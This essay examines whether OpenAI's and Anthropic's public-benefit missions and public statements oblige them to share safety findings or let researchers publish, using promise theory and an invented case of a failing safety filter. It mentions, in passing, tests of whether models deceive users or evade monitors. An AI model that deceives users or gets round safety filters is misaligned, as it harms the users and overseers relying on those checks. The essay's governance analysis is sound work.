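# Do public-benefit missions oblige AI developers to let their researchers publish safety findings?

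## What a duty to publish would be, and why the missions are thought to create one

OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that develop large AI models, have each written a public purpose, or mission, into their governing documents. OpenAI describes its mission on its web page *Our structure* as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most paid work) benefits all of humanity. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic describes its mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

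Both companies also employ researchers to study what can go wrong with their models. They might test, for example, whether a model deceives its users or whether the filters and monitors around it work. A safety finding is a result about the risks of an AI system or about how well a safeguard works. The companies publish many safety findings and withhold others. People disagree about whether the mission limits what they may withhold, and the question has two parts. The first is whether the company has a duty to share, meaning an obligation to make safety findings public in some form and by some route. The second is whether the researcher has a freedom to publish, meaning an entitlement to publish her own safety findings with no company veto, or only a limited one.

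### Why researchers need permission

A university researcher normally decides when and where to publish, but a researcher at an AI developer needs the company's approval. Her employment contract almost always requires her to keep the company's confidential information secret, and that includes unpublished tests of its models. Under US copyright law, the company also owns what she writes as part of her job, and technology companies' contracts commonly transfer staff inventions to the company as well. If she posts a paper without approval, she therefore risks dismissal and a lawsuit, even if the paper is sound.

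Resigning does not release her, since confidentiality terms usually outlast the job. Some companies have asked departing employees to accept further restrictions. *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary on the departure of senior safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024, discusses at length the company's nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Non-disparagement agreements bar signers from criticising the company, even truthfully.

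Researchers get permission to publish through prepublication review, in which the company approves, changes, delays or blocks their work. Reviewers may look for mistakes, trade secrets, customers' data, or details that would help an attacker. They may also consider how a result will look in the press. Outsiders almost never see rejected papers, so most evidence about refusals comes from former employees or from people who talk to reporters anonymously.

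One such account concerns OpenAI's economists. *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (WIRED, December 2025) cites four people who said that a perceived pullback from publishing had contributed to at least two departures from the team. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and serving as an advocacy arm for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that OpenAI had to act as a responsible leader. *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* (Gizmodo) reports that the sensitive material included data on the jobs that AI might replace. The account rests on unnamed sources and concerns economic research, which is related to safety research but distinct from it. Cunningham reportedly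 complained that publishing good work had become difficult, which is harder to prove than a flat refusal but can be just as effective at keeping a result unpublished.

### Ordinary corporations, charities and public benefit corporations

An ordinary business corporation exists to make money for its stockholders. Its managers can publish safety research while they expect it to increase profits, by attracting staff or reassuring customers, and stop when they no longer expect that.

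A charity has no owners to take a profit, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, gives the example of a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a library. She may deduct only the costs of the trip from the donations. If she misuses the money, the donors and the library's readers generally cannot sue. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, is responsible for enforcement.

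A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both PBCs under Delaware law, and Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires. Business practice offers little more guidance. The PBCs that already trade on stock exchanges, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than either AI company, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the form leaves boards considerable leeway even in how they report on their own public benefit. This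 is a problem for safety findings because managers who would rather not publish a bad result also write the account of how well the company is serving the public.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 the business became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints all of the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time. OpenAI reports that the Foundation held 26% of the shares when the change took effect, while Microsoft held about 27% and employees and other investors held the rest. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change go ahead in return for undertakings (the restructuring agreements). One of these, in the California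 Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

Instead of a charity above it, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose members of its board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the Trust's design as the company's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees serve a stated purpose, which mirrors the company's own, and have no particular set of beneficiaries. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026 (Anthropic 2026). According to Ortutay, the Trust elects three of the seven directors outright, and the other stockholders elect three more, with the founders holding 50.1% of that vote. The Trust nominates the seventh, who also needs the consent of a board committee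 that the founders will probably control. Approving or refusing a single paper is an everyday decision, and Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot determine the directors' everyday decisions and would have to go to the effort of removing directors if they disagreed.

A company can also claim a public-benefit mission without any special legal form. Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares all three developers and concludes that they end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest, whatever their structures. If she is right, a company's legal form is a poor guide to what it will do. The form may still affect what the company is obliged to do, since failing to meet an obligation does not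 remove it.

### Four duties, and one case

Suppose a researcher at a PBC tests a filter on a model the company has already released. The filter is meant to stop the model from answering dangerous requests, and the company's published safety report lists it among the model's protections with no information on how well it works. She finds that it often fails. Her draft paper gives the failure rate but leaves out the wording that gets past the filter, and colleagues have checked her numbers. Managers refuse to let her publish it because it would embarrass the company.

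Call this the safeguard case. It is invented, and real refusals are seldom so clean, since managers can usually point to a security worry or a weak method as well, and may sincerely believe in it. At least four different duties might apply, and talk of "transparency" tends to run them together:

- a duty not to mislead, which forbids the company to state falsehoods about its models or to create a false impression with half the truth;
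- a duty to disclose particular risks, which requires it to warn the people a known danger threatens, or an authority that can protect them;
- a duty to share safety research, which covers findings in general, including those that reveal no urgent danger;
- a duty to let individual researchers publish, which requires it to give up its veto over their safety findings, or to keep only a limited one.

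A company that says nothing about its safeguards misleads nobody. In the safeguard case, the company has released a safety report, and its readers will assume that the filter works. But the company could correct that false impression by deleting one line from the report, without publishing the paper.

Warning people requires more, because businesses that built products on the model may be relying on the filter and need to know that it fails. A private notice would be enough for them. If engineers repaired the filter that same week, there might soon be no danger left to warn about.

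In either event, other developers would not learn that a filter of this type is weak, and outside scientists would not get a chance to check the measurement. The duty to share is meant to secure both. Telling the overseers would not fulfil it either. Under the arrangements that Morley and colleagues describe, Anthropic's trustees can request information that they reasonably need, so trustees at a company with similar arrangements might read the paper without the public ever hearing of it. Yet the duty to share leaves the company a good deal of control. It could publish the failure rate in its own words, in an unsigned paragraph of its next safety report, and the researcher could not complain that it had breached this duty.

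She would object that the company, not she, decided what to say and when. Freedom to publish would give researchers that decision, but it guarantees little about what the public learns, because a company could leave its researchers entirely free to publish and assign none of them to test the filters.

It is wrong for any company to mislead customers or hide a known danger from them. If the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic add anything to a company's ordinary duties, they mainly add to the two more demanding ones, sharing research and letting researchers publish.

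Any of the four can be a moral duty, a legal one, or both. A company that breaks a moral duty acts wrongly and deserves blame. A legal duty needs a source in law, such as a statute or a contract, and is enforceable only if some person or official can sue or penalise the company. Two of OpenAI's safety policies, compared in the *Sept. 2026 Update* from Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the company's restructuring, show the difference. Under the older policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with outside parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards. Under the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to comply with European rules and a California law known as SB 53, it "may solicit and obtain input". Breaking the newer policy exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53. If OpenAI stopped inviting outside testers, it would go back on the older policy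 but might face no penalty under the newer one, which says only that it "may" seek input.

Even if a duty to publish is enforceable, the researcher may not be able to enforce it herself. OpenAI's PBC has agreed with the California Attorney General to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute. Because the agreement applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, a researcher who thought the annual report hid her results could write to the attorney general but would have no claim of her own under it.

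### The argument in premises

The case for saying that the missions create a duty to publish runs as follows.

1. The company has bound itself to a public mission.
2. Sharing safety findings is part of that mission.
3. So the company may not suppress its safety findings.
4. So its researchers may publish them.

Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks. Neither company's mission, in its short form, mentions research or publication, and a developer might claim to benefit humanity by selling safe products and publishing nothing. A defender of the premise can look for more specific commitments elsewhere, for instance in the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of the principles it follows in pursuing its mission. Or she can argue from the aim of benefiting humanity that a developer that hides a fault in its system makes AI development more dangerous, because several companies are building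 similar systems and the same fault is likely to turn up in others.

The step to line 3 also has to be defended. An organisation with an aim does not have to do everything that would serve it. A hospital devoted to the health of its town may choose between a new clinic and more nurses, and a developer may likewise choose between writing up one finding and investigating the next. A defender of the argument has to show that some refusals to publish are not choices between ways of serving the mission. Refusing because a paper would embarrass the company looks like a good example. But the managers in the safeguard case could reply that a paper that drives customers away damages the mission as well as the revenue. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads commercially, which would support that reply. The reply is not absurd,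 but it proves too much if it excuses every refusal that protects sales.

Three versions of the argument differ mainly over premise 1, in what they take to bind the company. Defenders of the promissory argument hold that the company promised openness about safety and must keep its word. A promise that mentioned safety research also supports premise 2, but if the company promised only to benefit humanity, premise 2 needs a separate defence. Defenders of the reliance argument do not need a promise. They hold that people acted on the company's statements, perhaps by taking a job or giving money, and that the company would wrong them by going back on what it led them to expect. How much safety research premise 2 covers depends on what those people could reasonably expect.

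The quasi-fiduciary argument is based on the company's position, which is compared to a trustee's. A trustee who manages property for someone else owes that person candour, so by analogy a company that undertakes to act for humanity would owe humanity candour too. The undertaking supports premise 1, and the duty of candour supports premise 2. OpenAI's Charter gives the analogy some support because it refers to a fiduciary duty to humanity, but Latsonas doubts that a duty so broad can constrain anyone.

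All three arguments mainly support the steps before line 4. A company that owes the public a finding could disclose it in its own report and still forbid the researcher to publish. Getting from line 3 to line 4 requires a further premise, perhaps that a company cannot be trusted to report its own failures, or that the researcher has a claim in her own right. The reliance argument comes closest to supporting the second premise, if the company recruited her by telling her that she would be able to publish.

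## What the companies' charters and public statements say about publishing

The promissory and reliance arguments both depend on exactly what the companies wrote, because the first requires a promise and the second requires statements that people could reasonably act on. "We publish our research" describes current practice, "we expect to publish less" is a prediction, and "we hope to publish" states an aim. Only a sentence such as "we will publish" is a commitment, which the company breaks if it stops publishing without a good excuse. If a company only described its practice, changing that practice later does not break a promise, though the description could have been false when written.

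### OpenAI's founding documents

In its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on December 8, 2015, OpenAI gave its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and added that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". A copy appears in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the company sent to California's registry of charities. "Seek to" makes open-sourcing an aim, and "when applicable" leaves OpenAI to judge when the clause applies. The clause also covers technology, not research results, so OpenAI could have complied with its wording by releasing a model's code for anyone to use and modify while withholding a study of how the model fails.

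In *Introducing OpenAI*, its public announcement three days later, OpenAI (2015) wrote that researchers "will be strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. This comes close to a freedom to publish, but an employer can encourage its staff to publish and still review every paper. It cannot, however, sincerely encourage them while routinely refusing papers that make it look bad. OpenAI made no exception for unwelcome or even dangerous results. It explained the policy by saying that, as a nonprofit, it aimed to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Its research now takes place in a PBC that has shareholders, so a reader could conclude that the policy lapsed along with the reason for it.

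OpenAI went further when it dealt with the tax authorities. It applied for exemption from federal tax in September 2016 and received it two months later. According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that year that regularly making its research public was "central to the mission of OpenAI" and that it "will regularly release its research results on its website". The word "central" supports the premise that sharing safety findings is part of the mission. The second statement is also a commitment, though a loose one, because a company can release results regularly and still withhold the unflattering ones.

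When OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, it wrote on a web page about its mission that it published at leading machine learning conferences and open-sourced software tools. It also wrote that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. This commitment limits OpenAI's reasons for secrecy but not the amount. Avoiding embarrassment is clearly a private benefit, so the managers in the safeguard case would break the commitment unless safety was their real reason.

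### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 and still has it on its website. The passage on publishing opens with a commitment to provide "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In economics, a public good is something everyone can use without using it up, such as a lighthouse or a mathematical theorem. The Charter's next sentence is about research.

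In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to providing public goods and adds, "Today this includes publishing most of our AI research". The quoted words describe OpenAI's practice at the time. "Most" allows for exceptions, and "includes" makes publishing one public good among several. If OpenAI later published a tenth of its research and gave away software instead, the description would be out of date, but OpenAI would not have broken its commitment.

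OpenAI then predicts in its Charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". "Traditional publishing" presumably means papers in journals and at conferences, which leaves room for other forms, such as the safety reports that developers now release with new models. The prediction mentions only safety and security, but it does not rule out other causes, such as competition or reputation. A reader in 2018 might well have concluded that OpenAI would publish whatever it safely could. In its March 2023 technical report on the model GPT-4, however, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, and gave the competitive landscape as a reason alongside safety. This shows that the Charter's list of reasons was incomplete. It does not show that OpenAI was holding back safety findings, because the withheld details concern how to build a capable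 model.

In the last part of the sentence, OpenAI expects the same concerns to have the effect of "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". This implies that as OpenAI publishes less about how to build AI, it should share more about how to make it safe. But OpenAI only predicts that sharing such research will matter more, and does not commit to sharing it. It has also switched from "publishing" to "sharing", which could include a private briefing for other developers or for a government. In the safeguard case, the clause gives the managers a reason to release the paper, and a stronger one as AI advances, but leaves open whether that reason must outweigh any reasons to withhold it.

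The Charter's sentence about research is a forecast, and it does not become a promise because OpenAI writes "we commit to the following principles" in the introduction. Those words could be read as making everything below them a commitment, but at most OpenAI would owe it to the public to act as though it believed the forecast. Even that obligation would have some force. If OpenAI expected sharing safety research to become more important and then shared less of it without a safety reason, it would be acting against its own stated view.

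OpenAI's Charter is more exact about competition than about publishing safety findings. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. It gives a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger, but has no comparable trigger for releasing a safety finding.

The Charter's section on long-term safety supports a duty to share more strongly than the sentence on publishing does. In that section, OpenAI commits to doing whatever research is needed to make AGI safe, and to promoting the "broad adoption of such research across the AI community". Other developers cannot adopt a technique they don't know about, so OpenAI has to disclose at least the techniques that work.

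It is less clear whether the commitment extends to failures, because it concerns adoption, and people adopt methods rather than failure rates. But the research needed to make AGI safe includes finding out which safeguards do not work, and developers who hear only about successes will adopt some bad methods. The commitment therefore seems better read as including failures. It still concerns the AI community rather than the public, and OpenAI might try to meet it by circulating findings privately among developers, although adoption by a handful of companies would hardly count as "broad".

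The Charter also contains nothing about whether researchers may publish. It mentions employees only once, next to the phrase about a fiduciary duty to humanity, where OpenAI says it will try to minimise their conflicts of interest.

### Later mission statements and the principles of 2026

US nonprofits describe their mission every year in a tax return that anyone can read. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024. The statement for 2016 and 2017 ends with "to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", and OpenAI used nearly the same words in its California registration. OpenAI dropped this phrase from its return for 2018, the year of the Charter. The phrase expressed an aim and concerned plans and capabilities rather than safety findings, so its removal fits the Charter's forecast that OpenAI would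 publish less. OpenAI did not replace it with anything about sharing safety research.

Gioino is mainly concerned about a different deletion. In its return for 2024, OpenAI shortened its mission to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", dropping the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argued that the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC will be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. OpenAI said it had changed the wording to serve the same goal.

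Gioino writes that every earlier return contained "safely", but in her own transcription the word first appears in 2022, and earlier returns have "safe AI technology". The shorter mission matches the one OpenAI put in its Charter in 2018. The deletion has a modest effect on publishing. No version since 2018 has included a commitment to share research, but a mission to benefit humanity safely would have made it easier to argue that safety findings are part of the mission.

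In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a new list of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which names democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It contains nothing about publishing research, on safety or anything else. Under resilience, Altman writes that OpenAI will work with other companies, governments and society to solve new risks. This would presumably involve exchanging findings, but he does not say whether the public would see them. He does commit OpenAI to being "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change".

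OpenAI now gives the Charter less prominence, but the Charter's statements probably still stand alongside the new principles. Euronews (2026) compared the two as an older and a newer version of the same thing, and *OpenAI public policy agenda* (OpenAI, 2026), published that June, lists only the five new principles as the guide to the company's work. However, OpenAI has agreed with the California Attorney General to publish the Charter as a description of the principles the PBC will use to carry out its mission. Given Altman's commitment to transparency, he also should have announced and explained any decision to abandon the Charter's statements about research, and *Our principles* contains no such announcement.

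In its policy agenda, OpenAI supports state laws that emphasise whistleblower protection and public reporting of safety incidents and catastrophic-risk evaluations. This is a position on what the law should require of every developer, and OpenAI does not pledge in the agenda to publish its own safety research where no law requires it.

OpenAI's alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as people intend, also have a blog. Its introductory post, *Hello World*, describes it as a lab notebook where they "aim to share work that otherwise wouldn't have been published". They mean early or minor results that would not make a full paper, not papers that managers have refused. The blog makes publishing less work for researchers, but it does not remove a manager's objection to a paper.

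### Anthropic's certificate, filings and essays

Anthropic's mission has changed less, and fewer documents record it. A PBC does not have to file the yearly public documents that the IRS requires of a nonprofit (Willison, 2026). Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificates of incorporation from Delaware, and each has a clause stating the company's public benefit. In 2021 this was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version of the clause up to 2024 ends with "the long term benefit of humanity".

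Neither version of the clause mentions publishing. Both cover developing and maintaining AI, but neither lists research as a purpose, which OpenAI's 2015 certificate did. The clause implies a duty to share findings only if developing AI "responsibly" requires disclosing how it fails. That is plausible for failures that other developers are likely to repeat, but Anthropic could accept the clause and reject this interpretation of responsibility.

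Anthropic repeats the clause almost unchanged on the cover of its October 2026 registration statement. It adds that being a PBC is consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility, but does not say there what the commitment requires. Other passages that reporters have quoted are similarly general. In one, cited by Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, the company says that it strives to bring humanity safely into an era of transformative AI. Ortutay also reports that the founders call Anthropic a "deeply values-driven organization" in their letter to shareholders. At the end of its announcement of the filing, Anthropic (2026) sums up its mission as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier".

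Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, including the possibility that its models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose such risks so that investors know what could hurt their investment. But Anthropic can describe a risk in general terms without releasing the experiments that led its researchers to worry about it.

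Anthropic has written about publishing in less formal places. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 essay on its strategy, it said that it generally does not publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. This implies that it treats safety research differently, and on its company web page it says it regularly shares what it learns about safety with the world. Both statements describe practices that Anthropic could change without breaking a promise, although people who had joined the company because of them might have a complaint.

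Anthropic also wrote in *Core Views* that if AI turned out to be very hard to make safe, it would see its role as gathering evidence that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe, and sounding the alarm. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, says this committed the company to warn the world or push for a pause if the evidence supported doing so. The post also says Anthropic has no clear procedure for deciding when to halt.

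If the critic is right that this is a commitment, it bears more directly on unwelcome findings than the others do, since nobody can give a credible warning while hiding the evidence. But its threshold is very high. One weak filter would not show that AI in general is too hard to make safe, so the researcher in the safeguard case could not appeal to this commitment. There is also no procedure for applying it, so the company would decide for itself whether the threshold had been reached.

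The two companies' safety policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, cover more routine disclosures. In each, the company commits to releasing key results about major new models, but may leave out sensitive details. These commitments are firmer than anything in the mission statements. However, they cover the company's own summary of its tests, so a company could meet them in full and still refuse to let a researcher publish a study the summary draws on.

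### Google DeepMind as a comparison

Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation, but Google has also made statements about publishing. In its 2018 AI Principles, it committed to sharing AI knowledge responsibly by publishing educational materials, best practices and research. The principles as rewritten in February 2025 include investing in safety and security research and sharing what Google learns with others in the field. Like OpenAI's Charter, the principles describe what the company will do and give individual researchers no right to publish.

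Google, an ordinary corporation, has thus written about sharing safety research in terms at least as firm as those on Anthropic's company page. This is a problem for the view that the missions themselves create the duty. If public statements about research bind a company, they bind Google too, and the mission adds little. A duty based on the mission in a company's governing documents would not bind Google, but Anthropic's public benefit clause contains nothing about research to enforce.

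A defender can reply that a public purpose written into a company's certificate of incorporation gives outsiders more reason to take its other statements seriously. Google's history gives this reply some support. Ortutay recalls that Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

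### The statements classified

The table classes each statement by its wording, and two of the entries are open to dispute. OpenAI's 2015 statement about encouraging researchers could be read as a prediction, but a company that announces how it will treat its own staff is normally making a promise. Anthropic's passage about sounding the alarm could equally be classed as an aim, because Anthropic was describing the role it expected to play.

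| Statement | Class | What it covers | Addressed to | Individual researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, certificate, 2015: will "seek to open source technology" | Aim | Technology, "when applicable" | State of Delaware | No |
| OpenAI, announcement, 2015: researchers "strongly encouraged to publish" | Commitment to encourage | All their work | The public | Yes |
| OpenAI to the IRS, 2016, reported by the Associated Press: will regularly release results | Commitment | Research results and software | Tax authority | No |
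| OpenAI, early mission page: no secrecy for private benefit | Commitment | Information in general | The public | No |
| OpenAI, tax returns for 2016 and 2017, compared by Gioino: wants to "openly share" | Aim | Plans and capabilities | Tax authority and the public | No |
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018: publishes most research "today" | Description | AI research | The public | No |
| Charter: expects to publish less | Prediction | "Traditional publishing" | The public | No |
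| Charter: sharing will become more important | Prediction | Safety, policy and standards research | The public | No |
| Charter: will drive "broad adoption" | Commitment | Research needed to make AGI safe | The public, with the AI community as adopters | No |
| Altman, principles, 2026: transparency about changes | Commitment | Operating principles, not research | The public | No |
| OpenAI, alignment blog: share work otherwise unpublished | Aim | Early or narrow research | Other researchers | As authors of the posts |
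| Anthropic, certificates, 2021 to 2024, quoted by Willison: responsible development of AI | Aim | Developing and maintaining AI; nothing on publishing | State of Delaware | No |
| Anthropic, *Core Views*, 2023: generally does not publish capabilities research | Description | Research that makes AI more capable | The public | No |
| Anthropic, *Core Views*, 2023: would sound the alarm | Conditional commitment | Evidence that AI is too hard to make safe | The public | No |
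| Anthropic, company page: regularly shares what it learns | Description | Safety research | The public | No |
| Anthropic, registration statement cover, 2026: responsible development of AI | Aim | Developing and maintaining AI | Investors | No |
| Google, AI Principles, 2018: will share knowledge by publishing | Commitment | Educational materials, best practices and research | The public | No |

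## The argument from promising

OpenAI wrote in 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. If a manager there now blocked a paper because it would look bad, many people would call that a broken promise. People say the same about campaign slogans and advertisements, often without thinking that anyone had a right to hold the speaker to them. Whether OpenAI would be breaking a promise depends on what a promise is. Philosophers have given several answers, which lead to different conclusions about whether companies' written statements are promises.

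### What makes an utterance a promise

A woman who tells her neighbour that she will probably be at home on Saturday can go out without owing an apology. But if she has promised to stay in and let in the neighbour's plumber, she needs the neighbour's permission or a good excuse to go out.

John Searle, a philosopher of language, listed conditions for promising in his book *Speech Acts* (1969). The speaker must say that he will do something in the future. The listener must want him to do it, which is why "I'll burn your house down" is a threat, and it must not be obvious that he would have done it anyway. He must intend to do it, or at least take responsibility for having that intention, since people also make insincere promises. Most importantly, he must intend his words to put him under an obligation and the listener to recognise this.

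OpenAI's 2018 statement that it published most of its research fails these conditions because it describes what OpenAI was doing at the time. The statement about encouraging researchers does better, since it concerns something OpenAI would do, which its researchers presumably wanted and which technology companies do not always do. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI meant to obligate itself. A company has no single mind, so readers have to judge its intention from the wording and the setting. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote "we commit to" about stepping aside for a rival project, but "we are committed to" about spreading safety research. People use "we commit to" to make a commitment, whereas "we are committed to" often expresses only dedication, as when a hotelier says she is committed to her guests' comfort. But OpenAI also commits to all of the Charter's principles in the introduction, so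 the difference in wording is weak evidence at most.

John Rawls explained promising as a social practice with rules. On his view, nobody can promise without a rule that anyone who says "I promise" in suitable circumstances must do as he said unless he has an accepted excuse, just as nobody can hit a home run without the rules of baseball. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Rawls derived the duty to follow this rule from fairness, since people who accept the benefits of a just practice and then break its rules free-ride on those who keep them. A company benefits when recruits and the public believe what it says, so it would be open to this charge if it enjoyed their trust but didn't treat its words as binding. But Rawls's rule covers only words that count as promises within the practice, and a company could argue that its mission page doesn't qualify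 because everyone knows to discount such language.

T. M. Scanlon objected that a broken promise mainly and directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints, whatever damage it does to the practice. In *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) describes this as the main alternative to the practice view. His principle of fidelity is roughly that if A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something, A must do it unless B consents to his not doing it or A has some special justification. The principle applies when A knows that B wants to be assured of this, acts in order to give the assurance, and has good reason to think he has succeeded. All of this must be in the open, so that B knows what A intends and A knows that B knows.

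On this account, A can make a promise without using the word "promise", and breaking it can wrong B even if B loses nothing. A company could therefore make a promise in a blog post even if its lawyers had kept the word out, provided it wrote the post to reassure people who wanted reassurance. Judith Thomson held, by contrast, that a promise invites the other person to plan around it, and that breaking it wrongs him only if he suffers some loss. Her view leads towards the reliance argument.

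Two rival theories fit companies less easily. Seana Shiffrin holds that people have the power to bind themselves directly by promising, because without it they could not form close relationships on terms of equal respect, but an AI developer's relationship with the public is hardly close. Joseph Raz, who also thinks that promisors bind themselves directly, noted that the value of such powers needs a somewhat different explanation when institutions hold them. Margaret Gilbert treats a promise as a joint commitment, which exists only when each party has openly expressed readiness to enter it. On her view, a developer could have such a commitment with a researcher who accepted its job offer, but not with someone who only read its charter online.

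### The argument in steps

With these accounts in hand, the promissory argument can take a more exact form:

1. The company stated that it would share its research, or would not keep information private for its own benefit.
2. The statement was a promise, and went beyond saying what the company hoped to do.
3. The company owes it to somebody to keep the promise.
4. The promise is definite enough that withholding a safety finding to avoid embarrassment would break it.
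5. The promise is still in force.
6. So the company may not withhold a safety finding to avoid embarrassment.

Under this argument, the company may not withhold findings for one particular reason, but it may still withhold them for other reasons. This is narrower than a general duty to share.

The first premise is true of OpenAI, whose early documents contain both kinds of statement. It is doubtful for Anthropic, which has mostly described its practice, so the argument applies mainly to OpenAI.

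### Aims and promises

Critics can object that a mission statement expresses an aim rather than a promise. A charity that exists to end hunger does not break a promise every year that hunger persists, because nobody expected it to succeed on its own and it never gave an assurance that it would.

This is right about the missions in their short form, because no company can assure anyone that AI will benefit all of humanity. But a company can control whether it publishes research, so OpenAI could have promised to do that. Its statements about publishing therefore have to be judged separately from the mission they accompany.

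OpenAI's statement to the tax authority in 2016 that it would regularly release its research results was probably a description of its plans rather than a promise, although it looks at first like the best candidate for one. OpenAI wrote it for an official who had to decide whether to grant a tax exemption and who presumably wanted to know what the organisation would do. But an application for exemption mainly describes planned activities. The tax authority expects those to change, and its annual return asks nonprofits to report significant changes. A nonprofit that drops an activity it described honestly usually hasn't broken its word.

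OpenAI's 2015 announcement is a better candidate for a promise. OpenAI was a new laboratory that needed to recruit researchers, many of whom came from universities and cared about publishing, and it told them publicly how it would treat their work. This comes close to meeting Scanlon's conditions, because OpenAI knew that these readers wanted an assurance and had good reason to think its words would give them one. OpenAI assured them only that it would encourage them to publish, but routinely refusing unflattering papers would break even that assurance.

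A company can reply that readers discount corporate language. This reply has some force, but a company that makes it has to admit that it didn't expect people to believe what it said. The reply also exposes a weakness in Scanlon's account. Scanlon discusses a profligate friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. If expectations create the obligation, the friend's bad record seems to release him from it. A company known for abandoning its commitments would likewise owe less than a company that people trusted. Rawls's account avoids this result because it holds that saying the words under a fair practice creates the duty, whether or not the listener believes them.

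### Promises to humanity

A person who receives a promise can ordinarily refuse it, or later release the promisor from it. OpenAI's Charter concerns the interests of humanity, which can do neither. Critics can argue that the Charter is therefore only a declaration, since nobody can accept it as a promise.

Philosophers disagree about how much acceptance a promise needs. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which no one can be forced to accept, but he thinks a promise may bind as long as the recipient does not reject it. Humanity has not rejected OpenAI's offer to share safety research. Hallie Liberto describes promises to people who are absent, or whom the promisor has not yet identified, and argues that acceptance can come after the obligation has begun. On Gilbert's theory, however, the public would have to express its readiness to enter the commitment, and it never has. Gilbert's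 theory does not settle the question, because Liberman (2020) argues that for each of the most popular theories of promising there are marginal cases, promises whose moral force is hard for it to explain. A promise to humanity may be one of these.

Another difficulty is that, if only OpenAI can decide when its commitment has lapsed, the commitment resembles a promise to oneself. Thomas Hobbes thought such a promise creates no obligation, because whoever can bind himself can also release himself.

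Defenders of the argument can answer in two ways. First, a promise can benefit people who did not receive it. A man who promises his dying sister to look after her children makes the promise to her, but it benefits the children. Second, OpenAI made some of its statements to particular recipients. The California Attorney General, for example, received the restructuring agreements on the public's behalf and can hold the company to them. However, those agreements contain no general commitment to publish safety findings, so the second answer does not show that OpenAI promised to publish them.

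The other answer compares the Charter to an oath. Doctors swear to follow the rules of their profession, and Kyle Fruh argues that such oaths create obligations that the swearer owes to no one in particular. If he is right, OpenAI could have bound itself publicly without anyone accepting the commitment. But an oath without a recipient gives nobody a special right to complain when the swearer breaks it. Members of the public could fairly say that OpenAI had acted wrongly, but they would find it harder to say that it had wronged them.

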